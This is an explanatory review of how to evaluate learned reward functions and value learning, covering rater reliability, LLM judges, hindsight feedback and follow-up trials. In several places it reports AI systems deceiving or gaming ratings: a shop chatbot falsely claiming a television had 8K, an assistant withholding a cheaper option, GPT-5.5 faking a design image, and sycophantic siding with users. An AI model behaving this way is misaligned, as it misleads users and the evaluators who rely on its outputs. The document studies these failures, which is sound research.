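To illustrate the first theorem, suppose the robot can choose between a path with feature values (1,000, 0) and one with (0, 700). Under the true weights, the first is worth 500 and the second 350. Under Estimate A, they are worth 400 and 420, so the robot picks the second and loses 150. If every feature value is ten times larger, the loss is 1,500, but the alignment is still 0.98 and the relative reward is still 0.70. The loss in this example therefore grows only because the units change. The second theorem is more worrying because it concerns relative reward, which doesn't depend on units.

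*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* reaches a similarly negative conclusion about reward learning in general, finding that no worst-case guarantee of safety is possible in many reasonable settings. Such results prove that bad cases exist but don't show that they are common.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested how the measures behave in ordinary cases by simulating a robot navigating near people, a car in traffic and a robot arm serving drinks. For each task, they drew true weights and estimates at random and compared the measures over 1,000 combinations of user and problem. The average correlation between alignment and relative reward was only 0.41 for navigation and 0.45 for the other two. For one simulated user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the available reward. The average correlation between relative reward in training and in testing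 was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks.

The researchers computed these correlations from random guesses at the weights and did not train a learner. A good learner's estimates would cluster near the true weights, where the relation between the measures could be stronger or weaker. The tasks were also simple, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge. They suggest testing a learned reward function on several new problems, preferably including some chosen to expose its weaknesses, which takes little extra work. For the cup task, this would mean moving the laptop around the desk and reporting the regret for each position. Varying the surroundings during teaching, as Tung and colleagues do, should help the learner but does not replace this test.

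### Differences between an assigned goal and a real one

An assigned goal gives a clear score only if participants understand it as the researchers do. Knox and colleagues gave participants exact dollar values. Merker and colleagues told participants the four aims but not their relative importance, which they could only guess from three example paths. Someone who put more emphasis on protecting the laptop than the hidden weights specified would have lowered the learner's score with sensible answers.

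A verbal description can differ even more from the researchers' formula. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked a crowd to judge which of two clips showed a simulated figure standing, walking or running better. Fifty people judged each pair. The researchers trained one learner on the majority judgments and another on choices generated from each task's official reward formula, then scored both by that formula.

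After the first of ten rounds of feedback, the crowd's learner was ahead on all three tasks, but after the last round it was behind. It then earned 61% of the reward that direct training on the formula achieved for standing, 80% for walking and 53% for running. The other learner earned 96%, 91% and 60%. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people have more trouble guiding the figure once its movements are close to the target. The crowd may instead have had a different target in mind from the one the formula rewards. The gap was widest for standing, which is the easiest task to learn and the one where the crowd's choices matched the formula's least often. A low score against the formula doesn't prove that the crowd would have been unhappy with the result.

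Simulated teachers avoid the misunderstanding because their choices come straight from the formula. But the crowd's results suggest that simulated teachers are a good substitute for people in only part of the training.

Excluding participants who fail a comprehension test, as Knox and colleagues did, also makes the score easier to interpret. Otherwise, a poor score could be due simply to some people misreading the rules. But a product's users won't be screened this way, so the reported accuracy is probably higher than ordinary teachers would achieve.

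More fundamentally, an assigned goal is complete and explicit from the start, so participants can look up what a coin is worth. The laptop's owner may never have thought about how far to keep coffee from it and may work out a view during the lesson. An owner also has something to lose and may enjoy hearing that their view is reasonable, while someone teaching the value of a coin has little reason to care whether the learner flatters them. Studies with assigned goals could therefore underestimate how much a learner's agreeable behaviour inflates ratings. Paying participants based on the trained robot's performance would give them a stake in the result, but the goal would still not be their own.

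Assigned goals work best for comparing learning methods, because the researchers know what every teacher was trying to convey. They are less useful for estimating how well a learner will do with people's own values.

### Predicting the teacher's own choices

Teachers' own values have no known weights to compare a learner's estimates with, but researchers can still test whether the learner predicts the teachers' choices. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) did this with 388 people and an early version of GPT-4 in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Each person spent up to five minutes explaining their preferences in one of three areas: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

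GPT-4 asked some participants open or yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing news articles. Afterwards, the participants answered yes or no to new cases, and GPT-4 used the record of each session to estimate the probability that that participant would say yes.

The score, which Li and colleagues call p(correct), is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. A model that predicted an 80% chance of yes scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers then subtracted GPT-4's score before it learned anything about the person. Without this subtraction, a learner could often score well by predicting what most people would say. On average, participants' answers varied about as much as answers to a question that splits people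 77 to 23.

All three ways of asking improved GPT-4's predictions in every area, although for email addresses the improvement was significant only with made-up examples. Answering GPT-4's questions led to better final scores than writing a paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, and did better in 7 of 10 when the measure also included how quickly the predictions improved. People found the conversations no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less. The methods that were easier for people were therefore mostly the more accurate ones too, as in most of the robot studies that report both workload and accuracy.

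The held-out answers also revealed mistakes in what people said they wanted. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in .edu. A rating collected just after the writing, before the participant had seen a .edu address, could not have reflected this contradiction. For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than knowing nothing about the person, though the decline may have been due to chance.

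Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that scores on held-out cases don't require the true weights, so they suit studies with real users, but they depend on which cases the researchers include. If the laptop is at the left edge of the desk in every held-out case, a robot that has learned to avoid the edge instead of the laptop will still score perfectly. The researchers in the email and bread studies wrote the test cases themselves, and a different set could have favoured a different method.

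A learner's score is also hard to judge without knowing how consistent people are. Suppose each answer has a 90% chance of matching what the person would choose on careful reflection, and that the errors are independent. People asked the same question twice would then give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A learner that always predicted the considered choice would match only 90% of their answers, and the mismatches would be the person's mistakes. Researchers could estimate this limit by asking some questions twice.

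### Teachers who misunderstand the environment

A teacher's mistaken beliefs, like the owner's about how far coffee splashes, can shape their feedback and be taken for preferences. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people. They first gave participants an understanding of how movement worked in a simple grid world, then changed that understanding with written instructions. The changed beliefs affected all three kinds of feedback in the trial: choosing between two paths, correcting a path and switching the robot off.

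Suppose a teacher in the delivery game thinks the van skids on brick and might hit a sheep. The teacher will prefer routes that avoid brick, and a learner that assumes the teacher understands the game will conclude that the teacher dislikes brick far more than they do. If the researchers assigned the goal, they can detect the error by comparing the learned cost of brick with the true cost of $2. But they would need to ask the teacher about brick to find out whether the error came from the teacher's belief or the learning method.

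Testing on held-out choices can miss the error. The teacher avoids brick during both the lesson and the test, so a learner that wrongly infers that the teacher dislikes brick still predicts the teacher's choices correctly. It even scores higher than a learner that has correctly inferred the teacher's goal of delivering the parcel safely by the cheapest route. Agreement with the teacher's later choices is a good measure of correctness only if the teacher knows what each option leads to.

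A simple safeguard is to ask teachers to predict what will happen on a few routes before they label any. Researchers could also show teachers the consequences of each option, or give a randomly chosen half of them a correct explanation of the environment. If the learner infers different preferences for the two groups, it is probably learning from the teachers' beliefs as well as their wishes.

### Labels that the lesson may have changed

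A lesson can also change what the teacher wants, or at least what the teacher says. Someone who tells a chatbot that stealing bread is acceptable for a hungry child may stick to that answer later to be consistent. Leading questions could push people towards the learner's guess. In either case, the learner's predictions would look more accurate because the teacher had become easier to predict.

Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's preferences. For each test question, they compared the share of people who said yes after the conversation with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The shares were generally close, and the researchers concluded that the conversations had not shifted people's preferences.

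That conclusion is too strong, because group averages can hide changes in individuals. If 15 of 30 people would have said yes before the conversation, and six of them switch to no while six others switch to yes, the share is still 50% although 40% of the group have changed their minds. We would expect this pattern if a chatbot pushes each person further in the direction they were already leaning on related questions. The check would also miss modest shifts in a single direction, because with roughly 28 people in the writing group and 84 in the three conversation groups combined, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. The writing group also can't show how people would have answered without any lesson, because its members had just put their preferences into words.

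Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe findings by Treiman and colleagues that people often adjust their answers when they think these will shape a learning system, and sometimes override their own judgment to give the system norms they would like it to have. This can be reasonable, since people may want an assistant to be fairer or more patient than they are. But if they answer this way in both the lesson and the test, a high score shows that the learner can predict how they want an AI to behave, and the learner may still be wrong about what they would choose for themselves. Researchers should decide which of these they want to measure and tell participants whether an AI will learn from their answers.

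The best way to detect changes caused by teaching is to collect labels before the lesson starts, then ask the same people about the same cases afterwards. For yes-or-no answers,

accuracy after − accuracy before = share of answers that moved towards the learner's predictions − share that moved away.

Suppose the learner's predictions match 70% of the teacher's answers from before the lesson and 85% of the answers from after it. If a quarter of the answers changed, then 20% of all the answers must have changed to match the predictions and 5% must have stopped matching them. A study that collected answers only after the lesson would report 85%, and readers would not know that 15 points of it came from changes in the teacher's answers.

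Some of those changes might have happened anyway, so the study needs a control group. They could do an unrelated task between the two rounds of labelling and teach the learner only after the second. If 10% of their answers change, half towards the learner's eventual predictions and half away, the changes cancel out, and ordinary inconsistency doesn't explain the 15 points.

A teacher's shift towards the learner can still be an improvement, because a good question may bring up a case the teacher had never considered. Li and colleagues report that their method did raise such considerations. Having teachers repeat the labels a few weeks later, with no learner present, would show which changes last. Randomly assigning teachers to learners that ask different questions would help show what caused the changes. If teachers who started with similar views end up agreeing with whichever learner they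 were assigned, the questions have probably influenced their answers.

The early labels may affect the lesson, because people remember what they said and try to be consistent. Researchers can limit this by splitting the cases at random and having teachers label one half before and after the lesson, and the other half only afterwards. If the learner predicts the final answers equally well in both halves, the early labelling probably did little to distort the result.

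## Ratings by people other than the teacher

An outside rater wasn't at the lesson, so they can't have changed their mind during it. They also haven't worked for the result, don't own it and haven't been complimented by the learner. In the origami experiment by Norton and colleagues, outsiders bid far less than the makers did for the same frogs and cranes.

The work itself can still mislead an outsider. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, outside raters put too much trust in long explanations, and in the study by Wen and colleagues, the trained models misled outside evaluators. These people had no stake in the answers but found the mistakes hard to see.

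Adding raters other than the teacher helps only if each catches most mistakes and they aren't all fooled by the same things. If nine people each independently accept 40% of a learner's mistakes, a majority vote will accept 27%, but if each accepts 60%, the majority will accept 73%. If the same fluent wording fools all nine, they are no better than one rater.

### Experts who compare the work with a professional's

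*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, input files and a professional's finished work. Three graders independently compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. A score of 1 means no, 2 means yes, and 3 means yes and better than the professional's. The agent succeeds if most graders give it a 2 or 3.

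Graders have up to 20 minutes per project and must justify their score in writing. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but some work met every item and still fell short of professional standards, especially in design. They also recheck all the work that passes, to catch false positives. Graders know which version is the professional's, so someone who expects AI work to be worse could mark it too strictly.

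Graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because even the best agent in the paper succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each accepted 2.9% of the work at random would also agree 94.4% of the time. Graders' comparisons of two agents' work are better evidence of agreement, since they chose the same one of three answers 56.9% of the time, when chance would give 33%.

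Pass rates have since risen, reaching 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Graders who passed work at random at that rate would agree only about 73% of the time, so a new agreement figure would be more informative than the old one. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

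### Patients and clinicians

In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) offered German patients with rheumatic diseases ten chatbots that drew on clinical guidelines. Patients rated 2,671 of the 6,291 answers and liked 92.9% of those they rated. Two rheumatologists independently graded 100 randomly chosen answers, and the researchers used those grades to refine the instructions for a language model that graded all 6,291. The model classed 79.1% as fully correct, 14.9% as partly correct and 6.0% as incorrect.

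Patients chose which answers to rate, so the two sets of figures don't cover the same answers. But if the rated answers were typical, about 558 of them contained an error. Patients disliked only 190 answers in total, so they must have liked at least 66% of the flawed ones. In about two thirds of the dislikes, the complaint was that the answer was insufficient.

Some patients were better informed than the chatbot. In one answer, the chatbot wrongly said that no drugs of a certain class were approved for ankylosing spondylitis, because it relied on an outdated guideline. A user commented with the names of two that were.

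In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), lay raters and clinically trained raters judged the same GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. Among other things, they looked for endorsement, meaning agreement with the user about what had caused the problem or who was to blame. By majority vote, the lay raters spotted 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified. The lay raters also found replies written in the role of a friend about as helpful as those in the role of a therapist, although the friend replies contained more endorsement and fewer other ways of seeing the situation.

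The lay raters had not written the posts, so flattery can't explain what they missed. But the user may be right about who was to blame, so endorsement isn't always a mistake. The 60% therefore measures how well people notice a behaviour rather than how often they accept a wrong answer.

Lay raters sometimes give low ratings. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated answers to questions about cancer treatment decisions. They gave one of the two lowest trust ratings 49% of the time for the chatbot and 7% for physicians.

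Evaluators can also agree on which answer is better but disagree on which answers contain factual errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators with three levels of expertise compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines. Evaluators at every level preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. But beginners found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, advanced evaluators in 33% and experts in 56%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the evaluators scored 0.943 on which answer was better and 0.486 on factual errors. A single expert's judgment may therefore be reliable enough to rank two learners but not to serve as a gold label for each answer.

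### A community's verdict

Experts are less helpful for judging family quarrels. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues, who also ran the experiments on supportive and critical replies, gave 11 models 2,000 posts where readers had voted against the writer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

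The forum had blamed every writer in this set, so any disagreement with the forum counted as siding with the user. Even a model that judged at random would have seemed sycophantic. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team, avoids this problem by adding 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had cleared. When eight models had to give a one-label verdict, they cleared 44% of the writers the forum had blamed and blamed 25% of those it had cleared. Overall, they cleared about 60% of writers, compared with the forum's 50%. The models leaned towards the user, but less than the 51% figure suggests. They ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was harsher than the forum and cleared 35.5% of writers, to GPT-4o, which cleared 73.5%.

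Both papers acknowledge that the forum's verdict is an imperfect standard. In the balanced set, it was the verdict in the top comment. The voters also aren't a representative sample of the public. In Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, women wrote 81% of the 126,716 comments, all of which came from people who had stated their gender and age elsewhere on the forum. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a writer of their own gender, and 5.4 points more likely if the other party in the conflict was of a different gender. Differences this small won't overturn a lopsided verdict but could decide a close one. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead, so their finding doesn't depend on this forum alone.

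Forum members can also see each other's verdicts. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people judge conflicts from the forum, then showed some of them how its votes had split. Of those who saw the split, but no arguments, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of a control group. A thousand votes may therefore represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgments.

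Whether the majority is right depends on the question. If a user wants to know how strangers would see the quarrel, a fair sample of strangers will tell them. If the user wants to know whether they treated their sister unfairly, the vote is only evidence from people who have heard one side of the story. If the question is what this user values, the majority has answered a different question. Suppose 70% of owners want coffee kept well away from their laptops and 30% don't care. A learner that always keeps coffee well away from laptops matches the majority every time but is wrong for 30% of owners.

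### Language models as judges

Human graders are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge was an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The researchers set its pass threshold so that its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human graders' 3.3%. They then tested it on two newer models.

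| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did but greatly overstated the new models' success. If the human verdicts are correct, its false positive rate was at most about 3% for the earlier models and at least 12% for GPT-5.5. As in Fiedler's biology test, error rates measured on one model's work did not apply to another's. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model, and today's agents are weak at using 3D software.

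Model judges can be too generous or too harsh. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), a judge of mental health conversations gave the top grade in 88% of its ratings, while clinicians gave it in 46% of theirs. The clinicians disagreed with each other 57% of the time, which limits how well any judge could match them but doesn't explain why this one was so much more generous. The rheumatology judge was too harsh about whether answers were suitable for patients. It gave the top grade to 21.9% of them, while the two rheumatologists gave it to 93% and 86% of their sample. Of the patients who filled in the questionnaire, 84% found the answers easy to understand.

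Agreement also depends on what the judge is assessing. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Their scores had a correlation of 0.77 for verdict consistency but only 0.45 for factual consistency.

Some judges also reward formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared how people and language models chose between 30 pairs of texts with equivalent content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. Four models, including Claude and Llama, preferred markdown more strongly than people did, while GPT-4o's preference was similar to people's. The human readers hardly agreed with each other, so the comparison shows only that they had no strong shared preference that the models could be reflecting.

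To limit other biases, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judging each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and giving the judge a reference answer. It suggests countering the tendency to favour longer answers by telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or by cutting the longer answer until it is at most 20% longer than the shorter one. Cutting could remove an important warning at the end of an answer.

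### What an outsider can't know

An outsider can check whether a program runs or a drug has approval, but has to guess what the teacher wants. Even guessing what someone felt is hard. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels for the emotions in posts with the writers' own labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45. Language models did better than human outsiders on most emotions, so a model judge may sometimes guess what the teacher wants better than a human judge would.

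Part of the mismatch arises because teachers don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If the inconsistencies are independent errors, even an outsider who knew a person's considered preferences perfectly would match only about 80% of their ratings. This is a rough estimate based on 75 comparisons.

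Researchers can narrow the gap between an outsider's ratings and the teacher's by telling the outsider about the teacher. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people read a description of a user and judged which of two answers to a coding request would suit that user better. A rater who gets such a description also has to decide which parts are relevant to the request. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), model judges considered 40–60% of the facts about a user relevant to a request, while human annotators considered only about 20% relevant. The annotators were outsiders too, so the users might have judged relevance differently.

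### An outsider with the teacher's criteria

Suppose the owner of the laptop writes a note for an outside rater: "Keep the cup at least 30 cm from the laptop, wherever it is. Keep the cup level. Otherwise take the shortest path." The rater watches the robot carry a cup 100 times, with the laptop in various places. In the table, "the owner's view" means what the owner would think if they knew all the relevant facts.

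| What the robot does | Runs | Owner's view | Rater without the note | Rater with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilts a full cup | 4 | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects |
| Passes 20 cm from the laptop | 8 | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| Passes between the owner and the screen | 5 | Wrong | Accepts | Accepts |
| Keeps 30 cm away with an overfull cup that can splash 40 cm | 3 | Wrong | Accepts | Accepts |
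| Tilts an empty cup | 6 | Right | Accepts | Rejects |
| Anything else | 74 | Right | Accepts | Accepts |

The note cuts the false positive rate from 80% to 40%. It exposes a robot that has learned to avoid the edge of the desk, because the rater measures the distance after the laptop has moved. It also protects against a robot that flatters the owner or describes its rule confidently, as long as the rater judges only the path.

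The rater still misses the runs that block the owner's view of the screen, because the owner never thought to mention this. The owner also wrote "level" with full cups in mind and doesn't care about empty ones, so the note creates a new kind of error. A participant in the study by Li and colleagues made the same sort of mistake, writing a rule that excluded a .edu address they later accepted.

With the note, the rater approves 82% of runs, close to the 80% that are actually right. The figures are close only because the eight wrong acceptances and six wrong rejections nearly cancel out. Total mistaken verdicts fall only from 16 to 14.

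A rater who knows how far coffee splashes could catch the three runs with an overfull cup, but only if the instructions allow raters to question the note. Raters could also mark runs as "not covered by the note" and send them to the owner. The owner could then settle how to rate the runs with empty cups, if the rater suspects the rule wasn't meant for those. This would help with the blocked screen only if the rater realises that the owner might mind.

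## Ratings and measurements taken after the outcome is known

Another way to check a learner is to collect hindsight ratings, which people give after seeing the consequences. These ratings still come from the teacher, who knows what they want, but the teacher no longer has to predict what the learner will do. For example, an owner who forgot to mention the blocked screen to an outside rater will notice it the first time the robot passes while they are working.

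### Why an early rating is a forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation with an assistant. When the conversation ends, the user has not yet acted on the advice. What they will gain depends on facts about the world, such as whether a television has the feature they need. The two values are

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

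hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate model of the world predicts.

An assistant can raise the foresight value by persuading the user that the television is better than it is. It can't raise the hindsight value this way if the conversation isn't an input to the world model. The assistant still influences what the user buys, but after the purchase, nothing it said affects the predicted outcome. Training on early ratings therefore rewards an assistant for making users too optimistic, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

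The outcome can be simulated, even by the assistant's own world model. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulation, because the simulation's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user. But those errors can still do harm. If the world model wrongly predicts that every cheap television is reliable, an assistant can earn high ratings by steering users towards cheap ones.

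Their theory also puts a limit on how much a rating can miss by coming too soon. Benefits count for less the later they arrive, by a factor of γ per step. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after step N changes the difference in value between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 per day, the error is at most 3.1 after ten days and 0.05 after fifty, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 10. So if an evaluator judges past events well, a long enough wait brings their ratings as close as one likes to ideal ratings. However, this depends on the discounting. At γ = 0.9, damage that first appears after a year hardly counts, and an owner who cares about their laptop next year as much as today would have to wait far longer.

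### The simulated shop

To test the idea, the researchers built a shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, which comes from some of the same people. The customer chooses among three products, each with a price and eight features. They need one particular feature and otherwise want the lowest price, but they have to ask the chatbot what each product offers. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable product,

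utility = lowest price of any suitable product / price paid.

In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the two that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper of these scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. A third television costs $1,010, but the chatbot's information doesn't specify its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the third television had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 one.

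A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer during training. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy and said which service it preferred. It gave this preference straight after the conversations for ordinary RLHF, but for the hindsight version it first learned whether its purchase had the required feature. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons to train each assistant.

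Training Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback with one common method produced an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Utility is negative only when a customer buys something that lacks the feature they need, so at least 71% of these simulated customers must have done so. Training on hindsight feedback produced an average rating of 0.41 and an average utility of 0.18. When Llama-2-7B itself simulated the outcomes, average utility was still positive, at 0.12.

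Training on immediate feedback in the shop also made Llama-3-8B worse at a task outside it, telling whether an answer to a factual question was made up. The model was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

### Two ratings from the same shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people and randomly assigned half to each version of Llama-3-8B. Participants got a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the feature and the prices before deciding whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Regret here means returning the product, not lost reward.

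| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two assistants differed by only 0.05, about a third of the standard error, and the difference favoured the assistant that gave worse advice. A study would need more than 6,000 people per assistant to detect a difference that small reliably. The hindsight ratings differed by more than a point, in the same direction as true utility (p < 0.001 for both differences).

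Unlike the robot-teaching studies, this study also reports whether the more satisfied people within each group had better results. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight feedback (p = 0.0005), but not significantly for the other assistant (p = 0.47). With 100 people in each group, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.34 and 0.07. Early ratings were therefore of some use when the assistant was mostly honest and of little or no use when it wasn't, and a developer who has only the early ratings can't tell which situation applies.

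### How far the shop resembles real teaching

The hindsight ratings were so informative partly because the researchers told every buyer the fact that mattered most for the score. Real buyers may never discover that a television lacks a feature. The participants also had no use for the television and lost no money on it. The researchers assigned the requirements, so the study can't show how people judge advice about their own wishes.

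The assistants were small and are now old. In the human study, they gave replies written in advance, so participants could not question a doubtful claim. More capable assistants might mislead people more skilfully, or they might be more honest to begin with.

A language model also supplied all the training feedback. As a check, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model's preference every time. That result would happen about one time in 20 even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. A majority vote also hides the preferences of customers with unusual tastes, whom value learning is supposed to serve.

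A more serious problem is that hindsight may show the teacher only part of the outcome. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 model and had no reason to complain, because it had adjustable racks. The purchase scores 0.81, so the loss was modest, but the assistant had kept a good rating by withholding information. Ratings matched true utility more closely when the researchers gave the customer complete information in hindsight, but in real life people rarely learn about options they weren't offered.

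### Advice that people followed for weeks

Real consequences take longer to appear. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, followed up 2,302 British adults after a single conversation with GPT-4o. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They randomly assigned eight ninths of the participants to spend 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, they asked participants whether they had followed any advice and how they were feeling.

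Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, they answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not followed it. Their well-being had also improved more since the start of the study. A developer running the trial without a comparison group could have reported that most people act on the assistant's advice and feel better as a result.

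But people who had chatted about hobbies showed the same pattern. In that group, the 59.5% who reported following advice also rated its value about a point higher and had improved more than those who hadn't. Overall, well-being was slightly lower after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby, and the difference was no longer detectable two to three weeks later. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

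The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. Everyone had a conversation, and GPT-4o gave tips about hobbies as well, so both groups might have done better or worse than people who had talked to no one. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice.

Both main outcomes were self-reported. The researchers did not observe whether anyone followed the advice, and they combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety into the well-being score. Participants may have misremembered or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Well-being is also an imperfect measure of whether advice was right. Someone may still be anxious three weeks after leaving a bad job on good advice, or feel fine after avoiding a necessary argument.

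### Felt speed and timed speed

Even people who have seen the outcome may not know how things would have gone otherwise. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, randomly decided whether experienced software developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers did each task only once, so they could not directly compare how long it took with and without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). After finishing the work, the developers thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

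The slowdown no longer describes AI tools accurately. In a second experiment, begun in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original study and 4% less for 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed were withholding tasks they wanted to use AI for. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

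METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, who typically thought AI had made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The survey can't be checked directly against the experiments, since the people, tools and tasks were different. But METR looked closely at seven respondents who had given at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see the resulting work in two of these cases, and was confident that both respondents had overstated the gain.

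METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of the problems of the second experiment, because participants couldn't hold back tasks and none had to work without AI. They all had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study only compares two models, it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

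### The costs of waiting

Developers who refused to work without AI made the second experiment less reliable, and teachers who leave before a follow-up can do the same to a study of value learning. Suppose robot A has learned the right distance for 80 of 100 owners and robot B for 60 of another 100. A month later, 90% of the owners whose robot was right answer a survey, but only 30% of the others do, because most of them have stopped using the robot. If everyone who answers judges the robot accurately, A will seem right for 92% of owners and B for 82%, a gap of about 10 percentage points when the true gap is 20.

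Researchers can show how much this matters by counting the missing owners first as all satisfied and then as all dissatisfied. The true figure must be between 72% and 94% for A and between 54% and 88% for B. These ranges overlap, so the survey can't establish which robot is better. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 95% of participants came back, helped by higher pay for the second session. Among those who discussed a problem, the share who followed the advice would be roughly 72% if none of the dropouts had followed it and roughly 77% if all of them had.

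Waiting also helps only if the consequences appear in time. A robot that carries coffee too close to a laptop might have a 1% chance of ruining it in any week. After four weeks, 96% of owners would have had no accident, and their hindsight ratings could be as high as their first ones. After a year, about 41% would have had one, but many other things would have changed by then. It would be quicker to move the laptop, fill the cup with water and show the owner where a spill lands. Simulated hindsight is attractive because it avoids the wait in the same way, as long as the simulation includes the mistakes the learner is likely to make.

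An outcome may have causes other than the robot's behavior. A careful robot can spill coffee on a laptop because someone bumps into it, and a careless one can go months without a spill. Owners who rate the robot by what happened to their laptop are therefore partly rating luck. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording how close the cup came to the laptop on every trip, as well as whether it spilled.

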